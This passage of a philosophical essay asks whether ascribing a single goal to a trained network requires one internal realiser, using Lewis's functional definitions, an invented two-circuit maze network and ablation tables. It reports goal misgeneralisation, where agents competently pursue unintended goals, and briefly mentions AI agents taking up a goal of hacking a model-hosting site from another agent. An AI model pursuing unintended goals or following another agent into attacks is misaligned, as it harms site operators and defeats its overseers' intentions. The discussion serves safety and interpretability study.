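# Whether attributing a single goal to a trained AI system requires a unique internal realiser

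## What it means to say that a trained system has a goal

People who build, use and study artificial intelligence often say that a trained system has a goal. They say that a chess program wants checkmate, a robot is trying to reach the door, or a language model has a "learned objective" that its makers did not intend. They usually identify the goal by its role, which is to connect the system's inputs to what it does next and so help explain and predict its behaviour. Philosophers of mind have long defined desires, beliefs and pains in the same way, by their causes and effects, and they met a difficulty that also applies to machines. Such a definition refers to "the" state that plays a certain role, so it is much less clear what it refers to when two states inside one system play that role, or when no separate state does.

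People already commonly describe AI systems as having goals. Levine (2026) observes in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine also writes that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that this goal came from another AI agent rather than a human.

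### How training shapes a network

A neural network is a large calculation that turns input numbers, such as the colours of the pixels in a picture, into output numbers through a series of layers. In a typical layer, the network multiplies the incoming numbers by coefficients, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The coefficients are called *weights*, and the intermediate results are called *activations*. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations are calculated anew for each input. Anyone looking for a goal inside a network has to look among its weights and activations. The maze-solving network in Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, has about 3.5 million weights, and at one point roughly halfway through it produces 32,768 activations for each picture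 of a maze.

When a system's output selects an action, its *policy* is the whole rule that leads from observations to actions. Levine defines a policy as a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action based on everything the system has seen and done so far. For a network in a maze, the policy might assign probabilities to moving up, down, left or right for each picture the network receives.

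The weights usually start at random values, so the first policy is useless. During training, the network acts, a formula scores the result, and an algorithm calculates for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have raised the score. The algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly in the better direction, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. In *reinforcement learning*, the usual method for systems that act, the score is a *reward*, a number that the designer attaches to events in the environment. In a set of teaching slides, Knox gives a reward of 1 for winning a board game and 0 otherwise, and in a simple grid subtracts 1 point for every step, which favours short routes. When an action leads to more reward than usual, the algorithm makes that action more probable in similar situations.

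### Why the score is not the goal

Rewarding a system for reaching the cheese in a maze does not establish that its goal is to reach cheese. The reward belongs to the training procedure, and in a simple set-up like the maze the network does not receive it as an input. The reward affects only how the algorithm changes the weights, and after training the network can go on steering without any reward. Training keeps weights that produced rewarded behaviour in the situations that came up, and many different policies may produce that behaviour in those situations.

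The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed coins at random, the agent generally ignored them and ran competently to the end of the level. Other agents, trained with randomly placed coins in just 2% of levels, went for the coin far more reliably. The reward was the same in both cases and only the training levels differed, so the reward alone cannot have determined what the agent ended up pursuing.

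An agent that fell into pits in unfamiliar levels would have shown a lack of skill. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes acting incompetently in new conditions from competently pursuing a goal that nobody intended, and the CoinRun agent did the latter. Langosco and colleagues compare this behaviour with human evolution, in which selection for reproduction produced people who care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants.

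*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that common reinforcement learning methods do not, in general, produce agents that optimise reward. Under its definition, an agent optimises reward only if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. This is compatible with some network coming to pursue its reward, but it would do so because of what training had built inside it, and one would have to examine the system to find that out. Levine counts a theory that could predict a system's goals from how its makers trained it among the important advances still to come.

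### Role and realiser

The functional account, which does not equate a system's goal with its score, is easiest to see in a thermostat. The computer scientist John McCarthy made the device a standard example. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what one knows about its state. On this account, according to the blog series *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), a thermostat has three beliefs (the room is too hot, too cold, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK.

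In an old mechanical thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools until it closes a switch and starts the boiler. A dial sets how far the strip has to bend. The bend functions as the belief, since it varies with the temperature. The position of the dial functions as the goal, since it determines, together with the bend, when the heat comes on, and turning it makes the device work towards a different temperature. An electronic thermostat has no such dial, and a number in memory functions as the goal instead.

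To attribute a goal functionally is to say that a system has a state with a certain pattern of causes and effects. The state combines with the system's information about its surroundings to produce actions that tend to achieve the goal, and the actions change when the information does. This pattern is the *role*, and the state that plays it in a given system, here the position of the dial or the number in memory, is the *realiser*. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, draws the same distinction with a carburettor. A carburettor is whatever mixes petrol and air and sends the mixture on for ignition, and the object that does this may differ in type between a Mercedes and a Ford.

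An animal seeking food has a role with more parts. A mouse that is short of energy searches, eats, and stops when it has had enough. Hunger sends it to the left-hand bowl only if it takes the food to be there, so a description of the role has to include the mouse's other states as well as its body and movements. AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus at the base of the brain, are a good candidate for at least part of the realiser. The review *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* says that they respond directly to hunger and satiety signals in the blood, and that leptin, a hormone from fat tissue, makes them less active. *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* recounts that activating these neurons forces mice that have just eaten to eat again, and that adult mice that lose them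 starve within a few days.

The match between AgRP neurons and hunger is imperfect. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* reports that some but not all evidence shows that destroying these cells reduces eating, and the review mentions several populations of neurons that help regulate feeding. One can be confident that something in the mouse plays the role of hunger and still be unsure which cells do, or whether several groups play it together.

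To attribute a goal functionally is therefore to claim more than that the system behaves in a certain way. As Block explains, behaviourists took a desire to be a mere disposition to act, whereas functionalists take it to be a real internal state that causes the action. Some measures of goals in AI use only behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) counts a system as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices well by supposing that it is optimising for that goal, as with a mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Such a measure can support a claim about the system's *behavioural objective*, the objective that best accounts for what it does, but we cannot use it to determine whether the goal has one internal realiser or two.

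### Three questions in the word "single"

Saying that a system has "a single goal", or looking for "the" state behind that goal, can raise three questions whose answers are largely independent of one another.

More than one state in a system can play the same role. Suppose a house has two thermostats wired to one boiler, both set to 20 degrees, and either can start the boiler when the room gets cold. Two states then play the same role in one system at the same time, which is *redundant realisation*. These are the cases that challenge the philosopher David Lewis's formal version of functional definition, which requires exactly one realisation.

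Different kinds of state can play the same role in different systems that share a goal. For example, a mechanical thermostat holds its target temperature in the position of a dial, and an electronic one holds it in a stored number. This is *multiple realisation*. It does not imply redundancy, which is having several realisers within one system. A mechanical thermostat with one dial has a unique realiser of its goal, even though electronic thermostats realise the same goal differently.

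A system has *role indeterminacy* when several descriptions of its goal fit it equally well. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a mouse running towards cheese. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. Knowing how the system works internally may not remove the indeterminacy. Levine imagines connecting a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The device now cools the room, and the colder the room gets, the more cooling it triggers. Nothing inside the thermostat has changed, so whether "keeping the room warm" was ever the right description of its goal depended partly on the wiring outside it.

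Rajcic and Søgaard raise all three difficulties. They note that systems directed at cheese may work in radically different ways, and that even one system may contain several algorithms for pursuing it, and they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if that conclusion is right, it matters which difficulty supports it. If two mechanisms both steer a mouse to cheese, that is not by itself a reason to doubt that its goal is cheese. And even if the mouse had only one such mechanism, we might still be unsure whether its goal was cheese or something yellow.

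### An invented network with two circuits

An invented example makes it possible to hold some of these things fixed while others vary. Imagine a network that steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Its input is a picture of the maze from above, and its output is a probability for each possible move. During training the cheese lies in a different place in every maze, and the only reward comes when the mouse reaches it. After training the mouse gets to the cheese in almost every new maze, wherever the cheese is. (Langosco and colleagues trained the real maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, and it was less tidy: its cheese always lay near the top right corner during training.)

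The invented network contains two *circuits*, A and B. A circuit is a group of weights and activations that together compute something identifiable. Both circuits use the picture to compute the direction of the cheese from the mouse, but each has its own weights and activations and can work without the other. The later layers receive both results, take account of the walls, and produce the move. No other part of the network computes where the cheese is. We leave open for now whether the later layers average the two results, use B only when the signal from A is weak, or combine them in some other way.

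A and B have a claim to the goal's role because of their position in the network. The later layers turn the direction they receive into movement that way, so A and B make the system steer towards cheese rather than towards a corner or a wall. Considered apart from those layers, a circuit that locates cheese does seem more like a belief than a desire, since a camera with the right software could locate cheese without having a goal.

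The practical interest in this question comes from AI safety researchers, who would like to read a system's goals from its internals before it acts on them, and to change the bad ones. As Levine says, the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Researchers speak of "the" learned objective of an *inner optimiser*, a trained model that itself searches for outputs that score well on some objective. This wording suggests that there is one item to find. Researchers have had some success at both reading and changing goals. Mini and colleagues altered a single activation in their maze network, and it often headed for the place that the altered number marked, though they could not send it everywhere and the edit sometimes had no effect. Levine describes activation steering, the general technique, as often brittle and unreliable. In the invented network, a researcher who found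 circuit A and took it to be the cheese goal might well be right about what the network pursues, but whether editing A would send the mouse anywhere else depends on what the later layers do with B.

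## How a functional definition names an internal state

If "the goal" is to refer to something inside a network, its definition has to distinguish that thing from everything else in the network. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis 1970) gives a general method for turning a description of roles into such a definition, and *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) applies it to mental states. The philosopher Justin D'Ambrosio describes the method as the canonical way of formulating functionalist theories of mind. It includes a *uniqueness clause*, the condition that exactly one set of things fits the description. To judge whether talk of goals needs this clause, we need to know what it does in the method and why Lewis included it.

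### The detective's story

Lewis begins with a detective in the drawing room of a country house, explaining the death of Mr Body. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. On Tuesday night at 11:17, Y went to the attic and set a time bomb, and seventeen minutes later X met Z in the billiard room and gave him a lead pipe. The detective gives many more details like these but never says who X, Y and Z are.

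The listeners understand the names anyway, because they learn from the story what each of the three did. Suppose they then discover that the whole story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people. Lewis thinks they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard, given how the detective introduced the names.

Lewis calls "X", "Y" and "Z" *T-terms*, because a theory introduces them. All the other words in the story are *O-terms*, old words that the listeners already understood. The O does not stand for "observational", and O-terms can include mathematical terms and words like "because".

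### From a story to a definition

To apply the method, we write the whole theory as a single sentence, the *postulate*, or T[t]. Here t is the list of new terms, t₁ to tₙ, and T is everything else in the sentence. In the detective's story, t is the list X, Y, Z. Lewis assumes that all the new terms are names. This doesn't restrict the method, since we can always rewrite "is hungry" as "has hunger" and treat "hunger" as the name of a state.

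Replacing the new names with variables gives the *realisation formula*, T[x]. It is the detective's story with numbered blanks in place of the names, and it is neither true nor false until someone fills them in. An ordered list of things that makes the formula true when they fill the blanks is a *realisation* of the theory. Lewis calls such a list an *n-tuple*, so Plum, Peacock and Mustard form a 3-tuple, or triple.

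We then claim that the blanks can be filled, which is written ∃x T[x]. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", so the claim is true if at least one triple of people did what the story describes. This is the *Ramsey sentence* of the theory, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It contains none of the new names, but it implies everything in the old vocabulary that the original story implies. For a theory of the mind, the Ramsey sentence is the claim that a person has some states or other that are connected to stimuli, behaviour and each other in the ways the theory describes.

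The Ramsey sentence would still be true if two different triples fitted the story. Lewis therefore adds a stronger sentence, ∃!x T[x], where ∃! means "there is exactly one". In full, this is ∃y∀x(T[x] ≡ x = y), which says that there is a triple y such that, for every triple x, the story is true of x if and only if x is y. Lewis concedes that this goes slightly beyond what the postulate logically implies, but argues that it still belongs to the theory because a theorist who uses new words as names with definite bearers has implicitly asserted it.

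The definition is t = ιx T[x]. The Greek letter iota, ι, means "the", so the new terms name, in order, the members of *the* list that realises the theory. The right-hand side contains only old words and variables.

The "exactly one" applies to the whole list, and applying it to each variable in turn would give a different condition. Suppose a shorter story has two culprits, X and Y, and is true of three pairs: Plum with Peacock, Green with White, and Green with Scarlet. Plum is then the only X with exactly one Y, since Green has two. This meets the variable-by-variable condition but not Lewis's, which requires that only one pair realise the story.

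### A small theory of the maze network

The method also works for the invented maze network. Suppose a researcher disables circuit B by holding all its activations at zero, so that only circuit A is active. The old terms include "picture", "cheese", "wall", "move" and "causes". The new terms are b, for the belief about where the cheese is, and g, for the goal of reaching it. A small theory might have three clauses:

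1. The picture causes b, and b changes when the direction from the mouse to the cheese changes.
2. g stays the same from picture to picture, and because of g, b follows the cheese rather than a corner or a wall.
3. b causes moves that bring the mouse to the cheese.

Together, these clauses form the postulate T[b, g]. Its Ramsey sentence is true if the network has two features of any sort that stand in these relations to the picture, the moves and each other.

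The activations that carry A's result fit b, because they change with the position of the cheese and the later layers act on them. A's weights fit g, because they are the same for every picture, and if they had made A locate the top right corner instead, the same later layers would have sent the mouse there. No other active part of the network computes where the cheese is, so exactly one pair realises the theory if we treat A's result and A's weights as single items. "The belief about where the cheese is" then names A's result, and "the goal of reaching it" names A's weights, which correspond to the position of the dial on a thermostat.

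If the researcher switches B back on and the later layers act on both results, B's result and B's weights also satisfy the three clauses. Mixed pairs still fail. For example, A's result paired with B's weights fails the second clause because B's weights are not what makes A's result follow the cheese. There are now two realisations, and Lewis's definition requires exactly one, so b and g no longer name anything.

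### One realisation, none or several

Few people would disagree with Lewis about theories that have no realisation. Chemists used the word "phlogiston" for a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Nothing comes close to fitting the theory, so we say that phlogiston does not exist.

When a theory has several realisations, it is less obvious what its new terms name. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed interpreting new terms through the sentence ∃x T[x] ⊃ T[t], where ⊃ means "if … then". On this proposal, if anything realises the theory, the new terms name the members of some realisation. With two sets of culprits, X would be a member of one set or the other, but Carnap's sentence does not settle which. Lewis objected in 1970 that there seems to be no way to choose except arbitrarily. He also did not want to say that a true theory could have terms that name nothing. He thought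 either option would concede too much to instrumentalists, who regard theories as mere devices for calculation. We seem to understand the terms of a true theory without picking a realisation at random.

Lewis avoided an arbitrary choice among realisations by counting a theory with several of them as false. Its terms are then empty, as "phlogiston" is, and no true theory has empty or arbitrary terms. He replaced Carnap's sentence with two conditions. The first is ∃!x T[x] ⊃ T[t], which means that if there is exactly one realisation, the terms name its members. The second is ¬∃!x T[x] ⊃ t = *, which means that otherwise the terms name nothing. Here ¬ means "not" and * is a name that cannot name anything. Together the conditions are equivalent to the definition t = ιx T[x].

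A term that names nothing still has a meaning. Lewis's examples are "the moon of Mars" and "the moon of Venus", which name nothing because Mars has two moons and Venus has none. We understand both phrases and know what they would name if each planet had exactly one moon.

Under Lewis's rule, a term can name nothing even when only one candidate fits it. Suppose the detective's story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and also of Green, Peacock and Scarlet. Peacock set the bomb in both versions, but there is no unique triple, so "Y" names nobody, just like "X" and "Z". Lewis accepts the same result for mental terms, which he says stand or fall together. If a network had one candidate for its belief about the cheese and two equally good candidates for its goal, "belief" would also name nothing.

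Lewis argues that we should insist on a single realisation unless that standard is too high to meet. He also treats his account as a hypothesis about how people use words, and proposes testing it by finding out what an audience would say if it came to believe that a theory had several realisations. Calling the theory false would confirm Lewis's account, and calling it true would confirm Carnap's. If the audience could not decide, the two accounts would be rival ways of making precise a usage that our conventions leave open.

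In 1972 Lewis wrote only that we would be most inclined to call the detective's story false, and he did not report carrying out the test. His claim is plausible for a murder, since an accusation that fits two sets of people does not identify the culprits. It is less plausible for the mouse, because someone who learned that a second circuit also guides it to the cheese might take back "circuit A is the goal" but would probably not take back "the network has the goal of reaching cheese". Lewis later relaxed his view of such cases.

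### Can a theory expect only one realisation?

In 1970 Lewis saw no evidence in the way scientists propose theories that they do not hope for a single realisation, and no good reason why they should not. One of his examples resembles the maze network. A theory describes a machine by rules of the form "in state t₁, this input sends the machine into state t₂ and produces that output". Engineers later obtain a complete account of the mechanism and find states that obey the rules. Lewis says we can reasonably expect that no second set of states does so, because the account is complete.

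This expectation seems too optimistic for machines with duplicated parts. A complete account of the mechanism would let us count the realisations, but there could still be two, as there are when A and B are both active.

Adding claims to a theory can rule out a second realisation. The detective could exclude a second set of culprits by adding that X saw Y give Z the candlestick while the three were alone in the billiard room at 9:17. A theorist could add to the maze theory that nothing else in the network steers the mouse. But with both circuits active, nothing would realise that theory, so its terms would still be empty. As Lewis says, a stronger theory is less likely to have several realisations and more likely to have none.

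Lewis requires that only one set of things actually realise a theory, even if others could have. If Green, White and Scarlet had killed Mr Body in just the manner described, and nobody else had, X would have been Green. Likewise, if training had produced only circuit B, "the goal of reaching the cheese" would have named B's weights. The phrase keeps one meaning but names different things in different circumstances, so it is no objection to the definition that another network or species might realise the same goal differently. Schwarz, in *Lewis's argument for Humility*, quotes a later paper in which Lewis still draws this distinction, supposing that the true theory of fundamental physics has one actual realisation but several possible ones.

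A more serious threat came from a proof that no theory could meet Lewis's standard. *The Implicit Definition of Theoretical Terms* (Winnie 1967) divides the things a theory is about into observable ones, such as white patches on a screen, and theoretical ones, such as electrons. Some words apply only to observable things, some apply only to theoretical things, and "mixed" words, such as "bigger than", can apply to both.

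Suppose the theory is true, and we reinterpret it by swapping an electron and a neutron while leaving every observable thing in place. "Electron" now applies to what we used to call a neutron. We adjust the mixed words to match, so that whatever was bigger than the electron now counts as "bigger than" the neutron. The new interpretation has exactly the same structure as the old one, so every sentence of the theory is still true. Adding sentences to the theory does not rule out the new interpretation, because the swap preserves their truth too. By Winnie's second theorem, we can even replace all the theoretical things with numbers and the theory will still be true.

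Lewis accepted the proof but denied that it counted against him. A realisation in his sense has to make the theory true while all the old terms, including "bigger than", keep their meanings, even when they apply to theoretical things. Suppose A's result in the maze network changes places with an idle activation, one that affects nothing. On Winnie's construction, "b causes moves that bring the mouse to the cheese" is still true, but only because "causes" has changed its meaning along with b. In the ordinary sense, the idle activation causes no moves, and a researcher could show this by altering it and watching the mouse carry on as before. Winnie wondered at the end of his paper whether his result arose because the logical language he had used could not express causal connections.

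Lewis's reply seems right, but it only removes a reason to think that a theory can't have a single realisation. It doesn't show that any particular theory has one.

In *Logic and the Philosophy of Science*, van Fraassen (2011) thinks that the problem returns in another form. He cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1978 argument that if a property is just a set of things, there are so many sets that a Ramsey sentence will always be true in many ways. Lewis responded by counting only "natural" properties, those that mark real divisions in the world, but van Fraassen objects that we have no information about which those are. The criticism does not fully fit Lewis's 1970 paper, which distinguishes properties by what has them in every possible world, so two properties can differ even if the same things actually have both.

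A version of the worry does apply to networks, though. The state made up of A's result plus one idle activation changes with the direction of the cheese, and the right moves follow from it, so it seems to be a second candidate for b. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, holds that we must exclude such gerrymandered candidates to capture what theoretical terms mean. This one is easy to exclude, because removing the idle activation makes no difference to the mouse. It may be harder to say exactly where a circuit begins and ends.

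### Which assumptions belong in the definition

Theories are often slightly wrong. Suppose Y went to the attic at 11:37 and not at 11:17. The story is then true of nobody, but we would still say that there was an X, a Y and a Z. Lewis says that in such cases the terms name the members of the *nearest* realisation, provided that it is near enough and that no other is equally near. The maze theory needs this allowance because its third clause is stated without exceptions and the mouse misses the cheese in a few mazes. Nothing realises the theory exactly, but A's result and A's weights come very close.

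A near-realisation must still be unique. If two tie, the terms name nothing. If B loses track of the cheese more often than A does, they do not tie, and "the goal" names A's weights under the 1972 rule, even though B also steers the mouse. In 1970 Lewis had instead suggested replacing the theory with a slightly weaker one that every near-realisation satisfies. If A and B are both near enough, they both satisfy the weaker theory, so "the goal" again names nothing.

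For ordinary mental words, the theory consists of platitudes about how mental states are connected with stimuli, behaviour and each other. Everyone knows these platitudes, and knows that everyone else knows them. Lewis admits that nobody ever introduced "pain" or "belief" as a new scientific term. His working hypothesis, which he says he has not tested, is that these words mean what they would have meant if somebody had. Since a few platitudes may be false, he combines them into a *cluster*, which requires only most of them to be true. If the maze theory were a cluster, a pair of states would need to satisfy only two of its three clauses.

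This protects the definition against errors, but it also makes it easier for two things to fit. Suppose the researcher leaves B running and only cuts its connections to the later layers. B's result still follows the cheese because of B's weights, so B satisfies the first two clauses, although it no longer moves the mouse. Only A satisfies all three clauses, but if two are enough, both circuits qualify, and "the goal" loses its referent because of a circuit that has no influence on behaviour. A real cluster would have far more than three clauses, so the effect would seldom be this crude, but loosening the definition would still make it easier for more than one state to fit.

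Papineau objects to the cluster on other grounds. Lewis gives every assumption the same weight, and "most", if it means more than half, is a strangely exact requirement for assumptions that are hard to count. In Papineau's own simplified model, "yes" assumptions definitely belong to a term's definition, "no" assumptions definitely do not, and "perhaps" assumptions are undecided. The term has a definite referent as long as the "yes" assumptions alone pick out one thing and that thing also fits the "perhaps" assumptions. The term would then refer to the same thing however we settled the undecided cases, so we don't need to settle them. A functionalist would surely count the third clause of the maze theory as a "yes" assumption, which rules out the disconnected circuit B.

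Papineau concedes that a definition does not always pick out exactly one thing. Biologists found that several kinds of stretches of DNA meet the undisputed criteria for being a gene. "Belief", by contrast, may fit nothing. Some network models of the mind suggest that nothing in us has a certain internal causal structure. If that is right, and it is a "perhaps" assumption that beliefs have this structure, then it is indeterminate whether "belief" refers to anything. In such cases Papineau recommends tightening the definition, but he doubts that there is usually an objective reason to tighten it one way rather than another. For example, scientists once took both caloric (the supposed substance of heat) and electricity to be fluids. When they learned that neither was, they gave up "caloric" and kept "electricity".

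Like "gene", "goal" could turn out to fit several things, even in a network with one circuit. Someone who thinks locating the cheese is the belief's job might drop the second clause of the maze theory and require only that g stay fixed and combine with b to bring the mouse to the cheese. A's weights fit that description, but so do the weights of the later layers, and so do both sets together. A further assumption about what goals do would fix this loose definition. No such assumption can single out one circuit when A and B are both active, because they do the same job and differ only in ways irrelevant to goals, such as their positions in the network.

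### From role to identity

Lewis wanted these definitions partly to prove that mental states are physical states. He argued that mental state M is by definition the occupant of a certain causal role, and that according to physiology neural state N is the occupant of that role, so M is N. On his view such identities follow logically from the premises, just as the listeners had to conclude that X was Plum. Philosophers had usually thought that scientists choose to accept these identities because they make for a simpler theory.

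Lewis gives two versions of the physiological premise. Let r be a list of things we can describe without the new terms, such as A's result and A's weights. The *weak reduction premise*, T[r], is true if these things realise the theory. The *strong reduction premise*, ∀x(T[x] ≡ x = r), is true if they realise it and nothing else does. Together with the definition, the strong premise implies t = r, so the belief is A's result and the goal is A's weights. The weak premise implies this only if we also accept the original postulate, T[t]. Given Lewis's definition, that postulate is true only if the theory has exactly one realisation.

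When A and B are both active, the weak premise is true of each, but the strong premise is false of each and the postulate is false too, so both versions of the argument fail. In the simpler form of the argument, the premise from physiology fails because A's weights are *an* occupant of the goal's role but not *the* occupant. Replacing "the" with "an" would not repair the argument, because the same reasoning would then show that the goal is identical to both A's weights and B's weights, and so that the two sets of weights are identical, which they are not.

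A researcher who has found circuit A and shown that it steers the mouse has therefore established only the weak premise. To conclude that A's weights *are* the goal, she also has to know that nothing else in the network fits the role. Similarly, in Lewis's example, biochemists who want to identify a hormone with a certain chemical may need to know that the gland in question secretes nothing else. If the researcher takes it for granted that the network has such a thing as "the goal", she has assumed the missing premise without checking it. She could check it by *ablation*, which means disabling part of a network to see what the rest still does. If the mouse still found the cheese with A disabled, something else must have been playing the role alongside A, or have been ready to take it over.

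## When several internal states fit the role equally well

Suppose the researcher who found circuit A carries out the ablation check. She runs the network on the same 1,000 new mazes four times, with different circuits active each time, and counts how often the mouse reaches the cheese before time runs out. The results below are invented, like the network.

| Active circuits | Mouse reaches the cheese |
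|---|---|
| A and B | 96% |
| B only | 93% |
| A only | 94% |
| Neither | 11% |

Either circuit alone can find the cheese nearly as well as both together, so ablating only one can make that circuit seem to have little to do with finding cheese. Ablating A lowers success by 3 points if B is active, but by 83 if B is already off. Ablating B lowers it by 2 points if A is active and by 82 if it isn't. The two single ablations lower success by 5 points in total, while ablating both circuits together lowers it by 85. Researchers have also measured this kind of redundancy in real networks.

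The four percentages don't show whether A and B both play the goal's role at the same time. The later layers might average the two results in every maze, or they might use B's only when A's signal is weak, and either could produce this table. To find out, the researcher could leave both circuits on and alter B's result so that it points right when the cheese is on the left. The mouse will often go wrong if the later layers average the results, but will still go to the cheese if B is only a backup.

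This matters for Lewis's definition because the small theory of the maze network requires the belief b to cause the moves that bring the mouse to the cheese. A backup that the later layers ignore causes no moves, so A's result and A's weights are still the only pair that realises the theory, and "the goal" names A's weights. If A fails and B takes over, "the goal" names B's weights instead. Ablation can therefore reveal a backup in a network whose goal has only one realiser. From now on, we'll assume the later layers average the two results, so that A and B play the role together.

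### One goal or two

Two circuits can also agree because no test has distinguished between two different goals. A second network might be trained only on mazes with the cheese in the top right corner. Its circuit A computes the direction of the cheese, while its circuit B computes the direction of the corner. In those mazes the two directions are the same, so the four ablation runs could give exactly the percentages above.

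The researcher now tries 1,000 mazes with the cheese somewhere else, and records which place the mouse reaches first.

| Active circuits in the second network | Cheese first | Corner first | Neither in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| B only | 4% | 93% | 3% |
| A only | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Neither | 11% | 10% | 79% |

In the original network, both circuits would still lead to the cheese if it were moved. The second network heads for the cheese when only A is active and for the corner when only B is, so it has two goals with one realiser each. "The goal of reaching the cheese" names A's weights and "the goal of reaching the corner" names B's, and both names meet Lewis's uniqueness condition. The condition fails only in the original network, where one goal has two realisers.

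A researcher who had only corner mazes could not tell the two networks apart. This would not make their goals indeterminate, because a state's role includes what it would cause in mazes that nobody has run, and the two versions of B already differ in what they would cause there. For the same reason, no finite set of tests proves that the original A and B realise the same goal, since B might turn out to follow anything yellow. But we can assume for the sake of argument that they agree in every maze that bears on the goal.

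### Elliott's five sources of indeterminacy

Edward Elliott's *Of Mice and Madmen* describes what is left unsettled in terms of *schemes of interpretation*. A scheme, i, matches physical states with mental states, so i(P) = M means that someone is in mental state M if and only if they are in physical state P. A scheme fits better the closer it brings our everyday theory of the mind to the truth. Functionalists take the best-fitting scheme to be correct and, if several tie for best, hold that the truth is indeterminate between them.

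Elliott counts five ways in which such indeterminacy can arise:

- *Trade-off indeterminacy* arises when there is no exact way of measuring fit, or when two imperfect schemes tie because each does well where the other does badly.
- *Folk-theoretical indeterminacy* arises when the everyday theory is itself unsettled. It may be unclear, for example, whether the second clause of the maze theory is part of what "goal" means.
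- *Physical indeterminacy* arises when there is no fact about which physical state the system is in. This should seldom trouble an artificial network, whose weights and activations are definite numbers in a computer.
- *Role indeterminacy* arises when different mental states have indistinguishable roles. A mouse that goes left may want the cheese and believe it is on the left, or may want to avoid the cheese and believe it is on the right.
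- *Occupant indeterminacy* arises when different physical states play the same role equally well.

Elliott thinks that trade-offs, unsettled folk theory and physical indeterminacy are unlikely to make most people's mental states radically indeterminate. Role indeterminacy has had the most attention from philosophers, but A and B are a case of occupant indeterminacy. In both kinds, two schemes i and i′ fit equally well. They differ as follows, where g is the goal of reaching the cheese and g′ is some other goal:

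- role indeterminacy: i(A's weights) = g, but i′(A's weights) = g′;
- occupant indeterminacy: i(A's weights) = g, but i′(B's weights) = g.

The two problems need different remedies. Lewis hoped to reduce role indeterminacy by ruling out some contents of beliefs and desires as too unnatural. He could say, for instance, that wanting cheese is a more eligible goal than wanting cheese until next Tuesday and gravel afterwards. As Elliott points out, this constraint doesn't reduce occupant indeterminacy. The scheme that favours A and the scheme that favours B both assign the natural goal, so the constraint can't help us choose between them.

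Occupant indeterminacy can be very extensive. Elliott cites Hilary Putnam's argument that every ordinary open system realises every finite state automaton (an abstract machine defined by a table of states and transitions), because a system's physical states can be grouped into types in indefinitely many ways. Elliott thinks this problem seems to disappear once the definition includes more complicated causal relations among the mental states, as Lewis's does.

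The choice between A and B is a minor problem because the network has both sets of weights. It has the goal of reaching the cheese on either scheme, and the only open question is which weights are the goal. It would be worse if a system were in only one of the candidate states, since whether it had the goal at all would then depend on the scheme. Elliott argues that this problem arises for nearly everyone under Lewis's theory, which defines roles by what is typical in a large population.

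### A name with no bearer, or with two

Lewis originally held that the name of a doubly realised state names nothing. On that view, "the goal of reaching the cheese" refers to nothing while both circuits are active, so the network has no such goal. The network would acquire the goal when the researcher ablates B, which lowers its success rate from 96% to 94%. It is hard to believe that damaging a system can give it a goal while making it slightly worse at achieving that goal.

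To handle empty names, *How to Define Theoretical Terms* adopts a system by the logician Dana Scott, in which an identity is false if only one of its two names is empty. "The goal is A's weights" is therefore false, which seems reasonable. But an identity between two empty names is true, so, oddly, "the belief about the cheese's location is the goal of reaching it" is also true. This may just be a technical convention, but someone describing a network that works well would want to say more about its goal than an empty name allows.

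Lewis later moved away from this answer. In *Reduction of Mind* (Lewis 1994) he recalls that he used to think a name had no referent if two states occupied its role, and says that it might be better, "sometimes or always", to call the name ambiguous in reference. He leans the same way on "the moon of Mars". He does not say in which cases the older answer might still be right. He adds that Carnap's treatment, on which the terms of a realised theory name the members of some realisation or other, allows this change but does not require it.

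He follows a 1973 paper by the philosopher Hartry Field. According to the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Field argued that there is sometimes no fact about which of two things a term refers to, and that we should then say it *partially refers* to both. His example is "mass" as Newton's followers used it. They thought that a body's mass did not depend on its speed, and that mass multiplied by velocity gave momentum. According to relativity theory, no single quantity has both properties. Proper mass is the same at every speed, while relativistic mass multiplied by velocity gives momentum, so on Field's view Newtonian "mass" partially refers to each.

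In Field's case, each kind of mass fits a different part of Newton's theory, whereas A's weights and B's weights each fit the whole of the maze theory. Field's case is therefore closer to a trade-off in Elliott's sense. This difference seems to help Lewis. If a word can partially refer to two things that each fit part of a theory, it should also be able to do so when both fit all of it.

On the revised answer, "the goal" refers ambiguously to A's weights and to B's. Someone who says "bank" can usually tell us whether she means a riverside or a business, but a researcher who says "the goal" may not know that there are two candidates. We can't ask her which one she meant, so we need some other way to decide whether what she says is true.

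### True on every choice

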